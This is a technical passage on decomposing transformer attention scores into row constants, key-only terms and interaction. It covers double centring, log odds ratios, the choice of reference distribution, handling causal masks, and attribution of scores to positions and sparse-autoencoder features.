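Many other splits describe the same weights. Sui and colleagues also give one that uses the first query and first key as the reference instead of the means. The base weights are then the attention weights of query 1, which are 0.954, 0.029 and 0.017 in the example. Subtracting the first row and the first column from the score table and adding back the corner gives

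D_ij = S_ij − S_i1 − S_1j + S_11.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In this description, query 1 has no interaction by construction, while query 2 has some. Double centring D returns the same C as before, so the two tables contain the same information. However, each cell of D measures a departure from query 1 and key 1, while each cell of C measures a departure from the average.

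In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss the same problem for models that add effects of single variables and effects of pairs. One can move an effect from the single variables to the pairs without changing any prediction, so two models with apparently contradictory effects can be the same function. They propose defining pure interaction as the variance in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can represent. This definition depends on the data distribution, which they say researchers need to specify before interpreting the effects.

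Double centring applies this rule with equal weight on every query and every key. The table with entries r_i + c_j − g is the closest to S in squared error among all tables made only of row constants and key-only terms. The interaction is what remains after subtracting this table from S.

Yin and colleagues give a different argument for the means. Suppose we subtract a vector α from every query and a vector β from every key. They look for the vectors that make the resulting dot products differ as much as possible between keys and between queries, relative to the size of the vectors. The part of their objective that concerns α is

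Σ_i Σ_m,n [(q_i − α)·(k_m − k_n)]² / (Σ_i |q_i − α|² × Σ_m,n |k_m − k_n|²),

where m and n run over all pairs of keys. β has dropped out, because it is the same for both keys. A second fraction, with queries and keys swapped, depends only on β. Their Proposition 1 states that the sum of the two fractions is largest when α is the mean query and β the mean key.

The proof in Yin and colleagues' supplement maximises F − G, whereas the fraction above is F/G. Here F is the numerator for a given α divided by the total of the squared key differences, and G is Σ_i |q_i − α|². Moving α a distance δ from the mean query adds δ² to G for every query and adds at most that much to F, so the mean query does maximise F − G.

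Setting α to the mean doesn't generally maximise the fraction. Take four queries at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and keys whose squared differences lie 90% along the first axis and 10% along the second, with no correlation between the two. With α at the mean, (0, 0), F is 2 and G is 4, so the fraction is 0.5. With α at (10, 0), F is 362 and G is 404, so the fraction rises to about 0.90, although F − G falls from −2 to −42. The printed objective can therefore be higher at an arbitrary vector far from all the queries than at the mean. The decomposition doesn't depend on this argument, because the algebra holds for the means regardless and their least-squares property is a sound reason to use them.

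### The log odds ratio

Some comparisons don't require any choice of reference. For two queries i and k and two keys j and l, the log odds ratio is

S_ij + S_kl − S_il − S_kj.

A constant added to any row or column involved enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the result depends only on the interaction. It is easy to calculate from four attention weights, as log[(A_ij/A_il)/(A_kj/A_kl)].

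For queries 1 and 3 on keys 1 and 3, the scores give 5.5 + 5.5 − 1.5 − 7.5 = 2. Query 1 puts 54.6 times as much weight on key 1 as on key 3, and query 3 puts 7.4 times as much. The first ratio is 7.4 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2. This comparison shows only how the two queries differ, so it can't establish whether query 1 has a special affinity for key 1 or query 3 has one for key 3.

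The log odds ratio also limits how well any description without interaction can fit the scores. If we approximate the four scores by row constants plus key-only terms, the four errors must account for the whole log odds ratio of 2, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more in absolute value.

Double centring gives C_ij, the mean of the log odds ratio over all queries k and all keys l, including the cases where k = i or l = j, which give zero. For query 1 and key 1, the nine values are five zeros and 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. They add up to 4.5, and dividing by nine gives C_11 = 0.5. This interaction summarises how query 1 and key 1 compare with all the other queries and keys, so it can change when the text contains different ones, while the log odds ratio of the original four cells depends only on their own scores.

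### Precedents in statistics

Statisticians have long used this decomposition, which they call two-way analysis of variance. In an experiment on how fertiliser and water affect a crop, for example, each has its own effect, and the interaction is the part of the yield that depends on the combination. With only one measurement per combination, the interaction formula also picks up measurement error, and an experimenter can't separate the two without further assumptions. Attention scores for a fixed model and text have no measurement error apart from rounding, so C contains only interaction.

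Log-linear models apply the same idea to tables of counts, for example of people by hair colour and eye colour. *Multiple Correspondence Analysis & the Multilogit Bilinear Model* (2016) writes the general form as

log μ_ij = α_i + β_j + Γ_ij,

where μ_ij is the expected count in a cell. As written, the model has too many parameters, because one can move constants between the three terms. Centring Γ fixes them. The match with attention is close, with scores in place of log counts, but the softmax also fixes the total of each row at one, so α_i has no observable counterpart.

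*Some notes on Goodman's marginal-free correspondence analysis* (Choulakian, 2022) traces the choice of logarithms to a disagreement between Karl Pearson and Udny Yule. Pearson assumed that a table of counts came from two underlying variables with a joint normal distribution, and wanted to estimate their correlation. Yule preferred measures based on odds ratios, which need no such assumption. His 1912 principle was that multiplying any row or column of the table by a positive number should not change a measure of association. Taking logs turns these factors into the row and column constants that double centring removes.

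Choulakian and Allard (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Correspondence Analysis of Compositional Data*, also find the double-centred log table in Paul Lewi's work of 1976 and in John Aitchison's 1986 methods for compositions, which are data that record shares of a whole, such as a row of attention weights. Choulakian and Allard compare additive centring with a multiplicative version, which subtracts the product of the row and column means divided by the grand mean. Only additive centring is unaffected by row and column constants.

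Their comparison with Pearson's approach is useful for anyone who wants to remove sinks from a heatmap. An obvious shortcut is to divide each attention weight by the average weight of its key, so that a value above 1 looks like a special relation. Subtracting 1 gives the association index that correspondence analysis, a standard method for plotting tables of counts, uses when all rows have the same total. In the running example, the index and the interaction disagree:

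| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | index 0.07, interaction 0.5 | −0.39, 0 | −0.70, −0.5 |
| Query 2 | 0.02, 0 | −0.04, 0 | −0.22, 0 |
| Query 3 | −0.08, −0.5 | 0.43, 0 | 0.92, 0.5 |

The interaction between query 1 and key 1 is the same as that between query 3 and key 3, but the index is 0.07 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second. Key 1 has an average weight of 0.895, and no weight can exceed 1, so its index cannot exceed 0.12. The shortcut therefore hides interactions with sinks and other keys that receive much weight from all queries. It also gives query 2 and key 3 an index of −0.22, which suggests a negative interaction, although query 2 has no interaction with any key.

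Leo Goodman's 1996 solution was to apply the Sinkhorn algorithm before calculating the index, so that all rows and all columns have equal totals. Choulakian and Allard show that the result approximates the double-centred log table when the interactions are small. In the running example, multiplying the Sinkhorn weights for query 1 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, −0.03 and −0.45, close to the exact interaction of 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

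## Choosing what to average over, and handling the causal mask

Double centring compares each cell with an average query and an average key, so the result depends on which queries and keys go into the averages. Suppose query k has a share p_k in the average over queries, key l has a share w_l in the average over keys, and each set of shares sums to one. These shares are the reference distribution. The interaction is then

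C_ij = Σ_k Σ_l p_k w_l (S_ij + S_kl − S_il − S_kj),

which is a weighted mean of log odds ratios. Equal shares give ordinary double centring. Putting the whole share on one query and one key gives an anchored table like that of Sui and colleagues.

### One cell under different references

The next table applies several references to the running example. Queries have equal shares unless the row names a single query. The last column is the log odds ratio for queries 1 and 3 on keys 1 and 3.

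| Reference | Query 3, key 1 | Query 3, key 3 | Query 2, key 2 | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries and keys equally | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, plus a second copy of query 1 | −0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 2 |
| Keys weighted by their average attention | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0 | 2 |
| Keys 2 and 3 only | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Query 1 and key 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Query 1 and key 3 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |

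Depending on the reference, the interaction between query 3 and key 1 ranges from −2 to 0, although their score stays at 7.5 and their weight at 0.821. The sign of the interaction between query 2 and key 2 also depends on the reference. The log odds ratio stays at 2 because changing the reference only adds a constant to each row and each column of the interaction table.

A claim such as "query 3 avoids key 1" is therefore incomplete without a stated reference. A log odds ratio needs no separate reference because the two queries and two keys being compared are part of its definition.

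Some properties of the whole table also don't depend on the choice of reference. If every log odds ratio is zero, the interaction is zero under every reference. Sui and colleagues show that the anchored and double-centred tables have the same rank.

### The same choice in models of biological sequences

Biologists face this problem in models that predict the activity of a piece of DNA, RNA or protein from its sequence. A typical model adds up a constant, an effect for each letter at each position, and an effect for each pair of letters at two positions. Amounts can move between these terms without changing any prediction. Choosing one set of values for the terms is called fixing the gauge, and Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out a family of rules for doing it in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*.

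A score table fits their framework if we treat each cell as a sequence of two letters, the first naming the query and the second the key. The pairwise effect is then the interaction. The softmax also lets us add a constant to any row of scores without changing the attention weights. Similarly, in the model of DNA binding sites in *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013), normalising the probabilities cancels a constant added to all the letter effects at one position.

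*Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a minimal example with two one-letter sequences, A with an activity of 0 and B with an activity of 2. If the reference is the average of both, the constant is 1 and the letter effects are −1 and 1. If the reference is A, the constant is 0 and the effects are 0 and 2, so B still exceeds A by 2.

Biologists call the version with equal shares the zero-sum gauge and the version anchored to one natural sequence the wild-type gauge. Posfai and colleagues compared references on a pairwise model of GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, fitted to measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions. In the zero-sum gauge, the model's score for the natural protein is 4.47 above average, and pairwise effects supply 2.15 of this, almost half. In the wild-type gauge, all of the natural protein's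 own letter and pairwise effects are zero by definition. Both versions are valid, but interaction accounts for almost half of the advantage only in the zero-sum gauge.

A narrower reference can also make a mechanism easier to recognise. One group of well-binding variants has leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. When the reference is the average over this group, changing position 41 lowers the score by 3.39 on average and changing position 54 lowers it by 3.75, while the pairwise effect of changing both is +2.85. Posfai and colleagues conclude that either change alone destroys most of the binding, so the other has little left to reduce.

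Martí-Gómez and colleagues analysed a model of how bacteria start translating a gene into protein. They used five references, each with the same binding motif at a different distance from the start of the gene. Average activity depended on the distance, but mutations in the motif were overwhelmingly harmful under every reference. Anyone interpreting attention can run the same check by repeating the centring with several references and seeing which conclusions hold under all of them.

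### Which reference suits which question

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct reference is the true distribution of the data, which researchers seldom know. For a single prompt, we know every query and key, so equal shares are a reasonable default for asking what sets a pair apart from the rest of that text. But the result depends on the rest of the text, as the second copy of query 1 shows. Equal shares also count a key with an attention weight of one in a million as much as the key that gets nearly all the attention.

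Weighting keys by the attention they receive reduces the influence of keys that the head hardly uses. In the example, key 1 then makes up 89% of the average, so it nearly becomes the zero point. Its interaction with query 3 shrinks to −0.08, while key 3's grows to 0.92. The previous section found the same distortion when dividing each weight by its key's average. This weighting is also circular, because changing the key-only terms changes the attention weights, which changes the reference and therefore the interaction values, even if every log odds ratio stays the same.

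In a long text, whether the average includes the first token matters much less when all keys are weighted equally than when they are weighted by attention. Lee found that the first token's score was about 6.1 above the row mean in one head. In a row of 256 keys, leaving that token out lowers the equally weighted mean by only 6.1/255, or about 0.024. With attention weighting, if the first token is a sink that receives most of the weight, it largely determines the weighted mean, so leaving it out changes nearly every centered score.

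Pooling queries and keys from many prompts makes values comparable between texts, but it changes what counts as interaction. Suppose every query in a recipe favours food words. This preference is key-only when we average over the recipe alone, because all its queries share it, but it counts as interaction when we average over the pool, because queries in other texts lack it. The pooled average is usually better for studying what a head does in general, while the single-prompt average is usually better for explaining one heatmap.

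An anchored reference is the easiest to state, since each value is a single log odds ratio. But anything unusual about the chosen query or key affects the whole table.

All these references multiply a share for the query by a share for the key. The formulas of Posfai and colleagues also require the shares at different positions to be independent. A causal mask breaks this condition because the available keys depend on the query.

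### How much interaction a causal mask leaves

With a causal mask, the visible cells form a triangle. It isn't enough to leave the masked cells out of the means, because different rows then average over different keys. Take ALiBi's key bonus with a slope of 1, so that key j has a score of j for every query. This table has no interaction, but one round of centring seems to find some:

| | Visible scores | After row centring | After column centring |
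|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Query 2 | 1, 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.25 |
| Query 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.25, 0 |

Every entry in the last column should be zero. Query 1 gets an interaction of 0.5 with key 1, although key 1 is the only key it can attend to and so always has weight 1.

An anchored table shows how much interaction really remains. Sui and colleagues anchor to the first query, which doesn't work here because that query attends to only one key. But every query attends to key 1, and the last query attends to every key. The log odds ratio

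S_ij − S_i1 − S_nj + S_n1

therefore uses only visible scores, for every visible cell. It is zero in the first column and the last row. The remaining (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 cells can take any values, and every other visible log odds ratio follows from them.

| | Formula | 3 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scores | n(n + 1)/2 | 6 | 32,896 |
| Numbers the weights determine | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 32,640 |
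| of which key-only | n − 1 | 2 | 255 |
| of which interaction | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | 1 | 32,385 |

In the running example, the one remaining contrast compares queries 2 and 3 on keys 1 and 2. Its value is 2 + 5 − (−1) − 7.5 = 0.5. With the mask, query 2 has weights of 0.953 and 0.047, whose log ratio is 3. The log ratio for query 3 on the same keys is 2.5, so the weights also give a contrast of 0.5.

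Query 3 and key 3 had an interaction of 0.5 in the unmasked table. With the mask, only query 3 attends to key 3, so a key-only term can account for the entire weight of 0.111, and the pair shows no interaction. The same is true of the last key in any text. A researcher can avoid this problem by appending more tokens, because doing so in a causal model leaves all earlier queries, keys and weights unchanged. Query 3's score for key 3 can then be compared with the new queries' scores for it, although the resulting interaction depends on which tokens were appended.

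Other masks need a more general count. Coons and Sullivant (2020), in *Quasi-independence models with rational maximum likelihood estimator*, represent a table with missing cells as a graph with a node for each row and column and an edge for each cell present. If the graph is connected, the number of independent interactions is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus one, which is also the number of independent loops. A log odds ratio corresponds to a loop of four edges. If each token attends only to itself and the token before it, the graph is a chain without loops, so key-only terms can reproduce any heatmap exactly and the weights can't show any interaction.

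### Fitting rows and columns to the visible cells

One remedy is to look for the row constants a_i and key terms b_j that minimise

Σ_(j≤i) (S_ij − a_i − b_j)²

over the visible cells. The interaction is what the fit leaves over. It is the same whether we start from scores or log weights.

A program can find the fit by repeating the two centring steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough when all cells have equal weight, and that repeated passes converge for more general weights. In the ALiBi example, centring the rows a second time gives (0), (−0.125, 0.125) and (−0.25, 0, 0.25), where each value is a quarter of what it was after the first row centring.

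The factor of four holds for causal masks of any length. Averaging j^m over keys 1 to i gives a polynomial in i with leading coefficient 1/(m + 1), and averaging over the queries that attend to a key multiplies it by the same factor again. Each round therefore shrinks the components of the error to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of their previous size. Ten rounds reduce the component that shrinks most slowly by a factor of about a million.

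In the running example, the fitted interaction is 0.125 for query 2 with key 1 and query 3 with key 2, and −0.125 for query 2 with key 2 and query 3 with key 1. It is zero in the other two visible cells. Interaction makes up 0.8% of the squared row-centred scores, compared with 5% in the unmasked table. The scores are the same, but the mask hides most of the comparisons that revealed the interaction.

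The drawback of this method is that it compares later keys across fewer queries. Key 1 has all n queries, but the second-to-last key has only two, and its interactions with them must be equal and opposite. A large value near the start of the text therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a large value near the end.

Statisticians fit the same kind of model to counts when some combinations can't occur, and call it quasi-independence. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) uses it to test whether data on gender, age and health concerns show association beyond what the impossible combinations create. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, reproduces the row and column totals instead of minimising squared errors in the logs. On a causal heatmap, it finds the base weights that give each key the total attention it receives.

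Coons and Sullivant prove which patterns of missing cells allow an exact formula for this fit, and the triangle left by a causal mask meets their condition. In the example, the fitted weights for query 2 are 0.939 and 0.061, compared with actual weights of 0.953 and 0.047. For query 3, they are 0.835, 0.054 and 0.111, compared with 0.821, 0.067 and 0.111. This version can handle weights that have underflowed to zero, but the keys that receive the most attention dominate it.

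### Using later queries on a shared prefix

Sui and colleagues avoid the triangular shape of the causal mask by selecting a rectangular block of queries and keys. In a text of 256 tokens, for example, queries 129 to 256 can all attend to keys 1 to 128. No cell in this block is masked, so ordinary double centring works and every query is compared on the same keys. Rescaling each row's weights to sum to one within the block changes only a row constant.

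The block contains 127², or 16,129, independent interaction numbers, about half of the 32,385 in the whole triangle. It leaves out every pair of tokens in the same half of the text. Heads that attend mostly to recent tokens are hard to study this way, since most of their weight can lie outside the block.

For GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, Sui and colleagues used blocks of 128 queries and 128 keys. They restricted the analysis to non-local heads, which left six of the eight heads they had planned to study. They dropped two further GPT-2 tables because the prefix received too little of the attention weight. Results from such blocks describe long-range attention and shouldn't be extended to a head's behaviour as a whole.

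They list a theorem for full causal masks as an open problem, but that theorem would extend their results on approximating attention with low-rank tables. The two-way fit already gives a well-defined interaction for the causal triangle.

### Including scores that the model never uses

Anyone with the queries and keys can also compute the dot products in the masked cells and centre the full square matrix. Lee uses both versions of row centring. One subtracts the mean over the keys that the query can attend to, and the other the mean over all keys, including masked ones.

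| | Visible scores | Minus visible mean | Minus full mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Query 2 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
| Query 3 | 7.5, 5, 5.5 | 1.5, −1, −0.5 | 1.5, −1, −0.5 |

On the visible cells, the two versions differ only by a row constant, so they give the same attention weights. Only the first can be computed from those weights. The second is simpler algebraically because the full table still has rank at most d + 1.

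Lee compared the full and causal versions with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into rank-one tables in order of size. At 256 tokens, averaged over three models, the 20 largest components captured 98% of the full table and 92% of the causal one. Lee attributes the gap to the different row constants, but they can't fully explain it, because changing the row constants of a full table raises its rank by at most one. The triangular shape is a more likely cause if the masked cells are set to zero. A table with 1 in every visible cell and 0 elsewhere has rank n, even though it contains no interaction.

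Double centring the full square is riskier than row centring, because the column means mix visible and masked scores. No output depends on a masked score, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero. In the running example, changing key 3 from (1, −1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5, 1) leaves its score with query 3 at 5.5, so every visible score and every causal weight stays the same. But the masked scores of key 3 rise from 1.5 to 4.5 for query 1 and from −1 to 0.5 for query 2. As a result, double centring the full square gives an interaction of −0.5 between query 3 and key 3, where it gave 0.5 before the change.

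This freedom is greatest for keys near the end of a text. If a key is visible to d or more queries with linearly independent vectors, its scores with them determine the key vector. Even then, a masked score describes a query-key pair that the head never uses. Lengerich and colleagues show how a model's terms can mislead about cases that never occur. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. The problem disappeared once they separated out the individual effects of latitude and longitude.

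*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses the full square for five causal language models and writes the softmax over the whole row, without a mask. At 256 tokens, the models never use 32,640 of the 65,536 cells, almost half, so the paper's figures for how few components a score table needs describe the queries and keys better than the attention on the text. Its upper limit on the error in the attention weights still applies to masked attention, because the limit depends on the largest error in any cell of a row, and removing cells can't increase the largest error.

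## Breaking the interaction down by position, feature and direction

A nonzero interaction shows that a head prefers different keys for different queries, but this preference may come from the tokens' positions rather than their meanings. For example, a head might give a score of 5 to the token just before the query and 0 to every other token. For queries 8 and 9 and keys 7 and 8, the log odds ratio is then 5 + 5 − 0 − 0 = 10, a strong interaction. Replacing every word in the text would not change this ratio, because the head responds only to positions.

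The attention weights from a single text can't show whether the interaction comes from the words or their positions, since each position holds exactly one token. In the running example, the interaction equals (2 − i)(2 − j)/2 for query i and key j, but these values could just as well come from the three words as from their positions. To find out which, we need either other texts or the head's input vectors.

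### Tokens and positions in the first layer

In the first layer of GPT-2, the vector at position i is a token vector e_i plus a position vector p_i. Write W for W_qᵀW_k/√d, and leave out biases and normalisation for now. The score then has four parts:

S_ij = e_iᵀWe_j + e_iᵀWp_j + p_iᵀWe_j + p_iᵀWp_j.

Each of the four parts is a score table with its own row constants, key-only terms and interaction. Double centring is linear, so we can centre the tables separately, and their interactions add up to C. Centring matters because even the token-token part, whose name suggests pure interaction, can contain key-only terms. For example, if one key token raises the score equally for every query token, that increase is key-only. The token-position part may likewise contain higher scores for late positions that are the same for all query tokens.

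Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this expansion for the small version of GPT-2, using only the model's parameters. They first dropped the key bias, which they call "completely meaningless" because it adds only a row constant. The query bias gives two more terms, one for the key's token and one for its position. GPT-2 also normalises each vector before attention, which divides it by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. The remaining steps of the normalisation can be absorbed into the matrices and biases. That leaves six terms:

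| Term | Divided by | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Token-token | σ_i σ_j | links pieces of the same word or name, or copies of the same token |
| Position-position | σ_i σ_j | wave-shaped, higher for nearby keys |
| Token-position | σ_i σ_j | little effect on the weights |
| Position-token | σ_i σ_j | little effect on the weights |
| Query bias and key token | σ_j | large effect, favours rare tokens in some heads |
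| Query bias and key position | σ_j | rises with the key's position |

The last two are key-only terms. Kamoda and colleagues call them "self-assertion" terms and the first four "comparison" terms.

They were mainly interested in how a model reassembles words that its tokenizer splits. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". They computed the token-token term between "iens" as the query and each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al", as in "Aliens", came second. For "Korea" the top token was "North", and for "Einstein" it was "Albert". In head 1, by contrast, a token tends to score highest with itself.

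They then compared these scores with how often each token precedes the query token in a large collection of web pages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 1 averaged 0.40. The ranking uses uncentred scores, so a key token that scores high for every query token would also rank high. The different top-scoring key tokens for "iens", "Korea" and "Einstein" are therefore better evidence of interaction than the average of 0.88. Subtracting each key token's mean score over all query tokens before ranking would settle whether that average reflects interaction. This requires no text, because the vocabulary can serve as the reference distribution.

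Both position terms favour nearby keys. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the weight concentrated near the query and the waves almost disappeared. They compared this prediction with average weights on real text for the query at position 500. Head 7 matched it well, but head 1 also put weight on more distant tokens, because its token-token scores range from about −50 to 100 (before division by √d), while its position-position scores mostly stay between −40 and 0.

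To measure how much each term matters, they removed it from the scores and calculated how much the attention weights changed. This is a sensible test because a row constant inside a term can't affect the result, but it doesn't show how much of the token-token term's effect depends only on the key.

The division by σ also prevents a complete separation of token and position, because σ depends on both. σ is nearly the same at most positions but much larger at the first. The position scores there would be negative without normalisation, and dividing by a large σ brings them closer to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how GPT-2 makes the first token an attention sink. In longer texts, the bonus for nearby tokens can exceed this effect.

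They conclude that the scores can't be split into comparison and self-assertion terms in newer models without biases, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. That is true if the split is made by expansion but not if it is made by centring, because a model without a query bias still has a mean query.

### Heads with a clear pattern and little interaction

For a fixed query, the exponential turns a sum of position and token terms into a product. If we ignore the small dependence on σ, the weight on key j is proportional to its position factor times its token factor. Plotting the position factors alone shows how the head would spread its weight if every token were the same.

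Six of the twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer have nearly the same position factors, which decay roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens. Their token factors change little across query tokens. One of the six favours content words, and another favours function words such as "the".

On a heatmap, such a head shows a band along the diagonal, crossed by dark columns at certain words. Hardly any of this structure is interaction. An exponential decay in the weights is a linear penalty on the scores. Under a causal mask, this penalty is a key-only term, as with ALiBi. The token factors are also key-only, to the extent that they don't depend on the query. The head therefore computes something close to a running average of the recent text, with a fixed weight for each word. Later parts of the model can use this average to recognise the language or subject of a passage.

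The other heads in the layer include three that attend mostly to the previous five tokens and two that attend to earlier copies of the query token. Head 7 is in the first group and head 1 in the second, which fits what Kamoda and colleagues found. The heads that attend to copies must have interaction between tokens, because the key they attend to most changes with the query token.

### Position and context in deeper layers

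After the first layer, a vector is no longer a token vector plus a position vector, because each layer has added something to it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, estimate the two parts by averaging. They run thousands of texts through a model and write the vector at position t of text c as

h_ct = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_ct.

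Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, pos_t is the mean at position t across texts minus μ, and ctx_c is the mean of text c across positions minus μ. The residual is what remains. This is the earlier two-way analysis of variance, with vectors in place of numbers and texts and positions in place of queries and keys. Song and Zhong combine ctx_c and the residual into one vector, cvec, which contains everything the position alone doesn't predict.

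Multiplying out the score again gives four parts (pos-pos, pos-cvec, cvec-pos and cvec-cvec), but only because they set μ to zero "for convenience". Keeping μ gives nine products, five of which contain μ. Three of these have μ on the key side, so they are row constants and cancel. The other two, μᵀW pos_j and μᵀW cvec_j, are key-only terms that do change the weights, but plots of the four parts leave them out. The omission could be serious in models whose token vectors share a large common direction, like those in which Cheng and colleagues traced slash patterns to such a direction.

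Song and Zhong applied the split to induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. After "A B … A", these heads attend to the earlier B. Heatmaps show some heads attending to neighbouring tokens, some to copies of the current token and some to the token after a copy. The pos-pos part accounts for most of the first pattern, and the cvec-cvec part accounts for the other two. Song and Zhong infer that induction heads match tokens rather than rely on memorised distances.

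The average heatmap over many texts can differ from the positional part. The cross terms average out because cvec has a mean of zero at every position, but the cvec-cvec part may not, because the query and the key come from the same text and their contents are related. For example, if neighbouring tokens tend to have similar contents, a head that matches contents will show a band near the diagonal even in the average of thousands of heatmaps.

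The size of the positional part differs greatly between models. Song and Zhong measured it relative to the vectors after subtracting μ, and found 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same collection of web pages. BLOOM uses ALiBi and Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which both introduce position when computing the scores, so a small pos_t doesn't mean that these models' heads ignore position.

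The positional and context vectors are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05. This alone does not make the cross terms in the score small, because W could map a positional direction onto a context direction. Song and Zhong also found that in many GPT-2 heads, W is roughly a small block that acts on the positional directions plus a diagonal part that strengthens or weakens individual entries. This form keeps the cross terms small, which agrees with their small effect in the first layer.

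### Attributing a score to features

Position and context are broad categories. A finer method divides each vector into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties, such as "this token is a first name". The vectors in question belong to the residual stream, the running sum at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train for this purpose, approximates each vector as a sum of a few features:

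x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) v_f + bias + error,

where v_f is the direction of feature f and a_f(i) is how active it is at position i. The score is then a sum over pairs of features, one from the query's position and one from the key's, plus terms that contain the bias and the error. A pair of features f and g contributes a_f(i) a_g(j) v_fᵀWv_g.

Double centring replaces each activation by its difference from the mean. Apart from the error terms,

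C_ij = Σ_f Σ_g (a_f(i) − ā_f)(a_g(j) − ā_g) v_fᵀWv_g,

where ā_f is the mean over the queries and ā_g the mean over the keys. If feature g is equally active at every key, the second bracket is zero and the pair contributes only row constants. If feature f is equally active at every query, the first bracket is zero, and the pair contributes a key-only term (and possibly a row constant). A pair of features can account for interaction only if f varies between queries and g varies between keys. The bias is the same everywhere, so it drops out of C.

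The running example contains one case of each kind if we treat the three entries of its vectors as three features, each of which interacts only with itself:

| Feature | Activation on queries 1, 2, 3 | Activation on keys 1, 2, 3 | Contribution to query 3, key 1 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 3, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | row constant |
| Second entry | 1, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2 | key-only |
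| Third entry | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | interaction |

The contributions add up to the score of 7.5. If we rank them by size, the first feature accounts for 80% of the score, although removing it from the keys would leave every attention weight unchanged. The only feature that contains information about this particular pair ranks last, and it lowers the score.

Kamath and colleagues use such a ranking for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They multiply out the score, including the bias and error terms, and list the resulting terms by magnitude. They describe no centring step, so a term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias can appear near the top of the list even though the softmax cancels it. They interpret the interaction between the query-side bias and name features at the key as a general tendency to attend to names. This is sound, because the term depends only on the key. But a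 feature that is active at every query has the same effect as the bias, and the list would not identify it as general.

They also point out that their method explains scores, not the attention pattern, which depends on competition between keys. Their lists include negative contributions at other positions, but finding the important ones takes manual inspection. Centring partly helps with this. If we subtract ā_g from each key-side activation, every pair of features gives its contribution to the row-centred score, which is what the softmax uses. To explain why key j received more attention than another key l, we can use a_g(j) − a_g(l) instead. Neither calculation determines which key l to compare with j.

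One of their prompts shows that several feature interactions can contribute to a single score. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active at both positions and interacts with itself. The cross terms are weak, so the table of contributions by query feature and key feature has a rank of at least two, and no single pair of features can summarize it.

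Interventions give stronger evidence than a list of contributions. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others if they clash. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side only. The first group of heads then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Since the keys stayed the same, a key-only term can't explain the change in weights, and neither can a row constant, so the intervention must have changed the interaction.

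Other work looks for small groups of directions without a predefined list of features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding low-dimensional features that earlier parts of a model write into tokens and that cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including subspaces for a word's category. It then divides the scores among them, which is possible because a score is linear in the query. Any such division gives a share of the raw score to a query component that has the same dot product with every key, even though that component doesn't affect the attention weights, so it is best to subtract the mean key first.

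### Changing the basis of queries and keys

Features are directions in the residual stream, but many researchers look directly at a head's queries and keys. They compare lengths, plot principal components (the directions in which vectors vary most) or measure how far the vectors spread. Here the other gauge freedom, a change of basis, gets in the way. Put the queries in the rows of a matrix Q and the keys in the rows of K, and choose any invertible d × d matrix S. Then

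(QS)(KS⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QSS⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

where S⁻ᵀ is the inverse of S, transposed, so every score stays the same.

For a head with d = 64, S has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them works. The change can also be built into the model permanently by applying it to the matrices that produce queries and keys. *Architecture Before the Formula* notes that the query and key biases must then change too.

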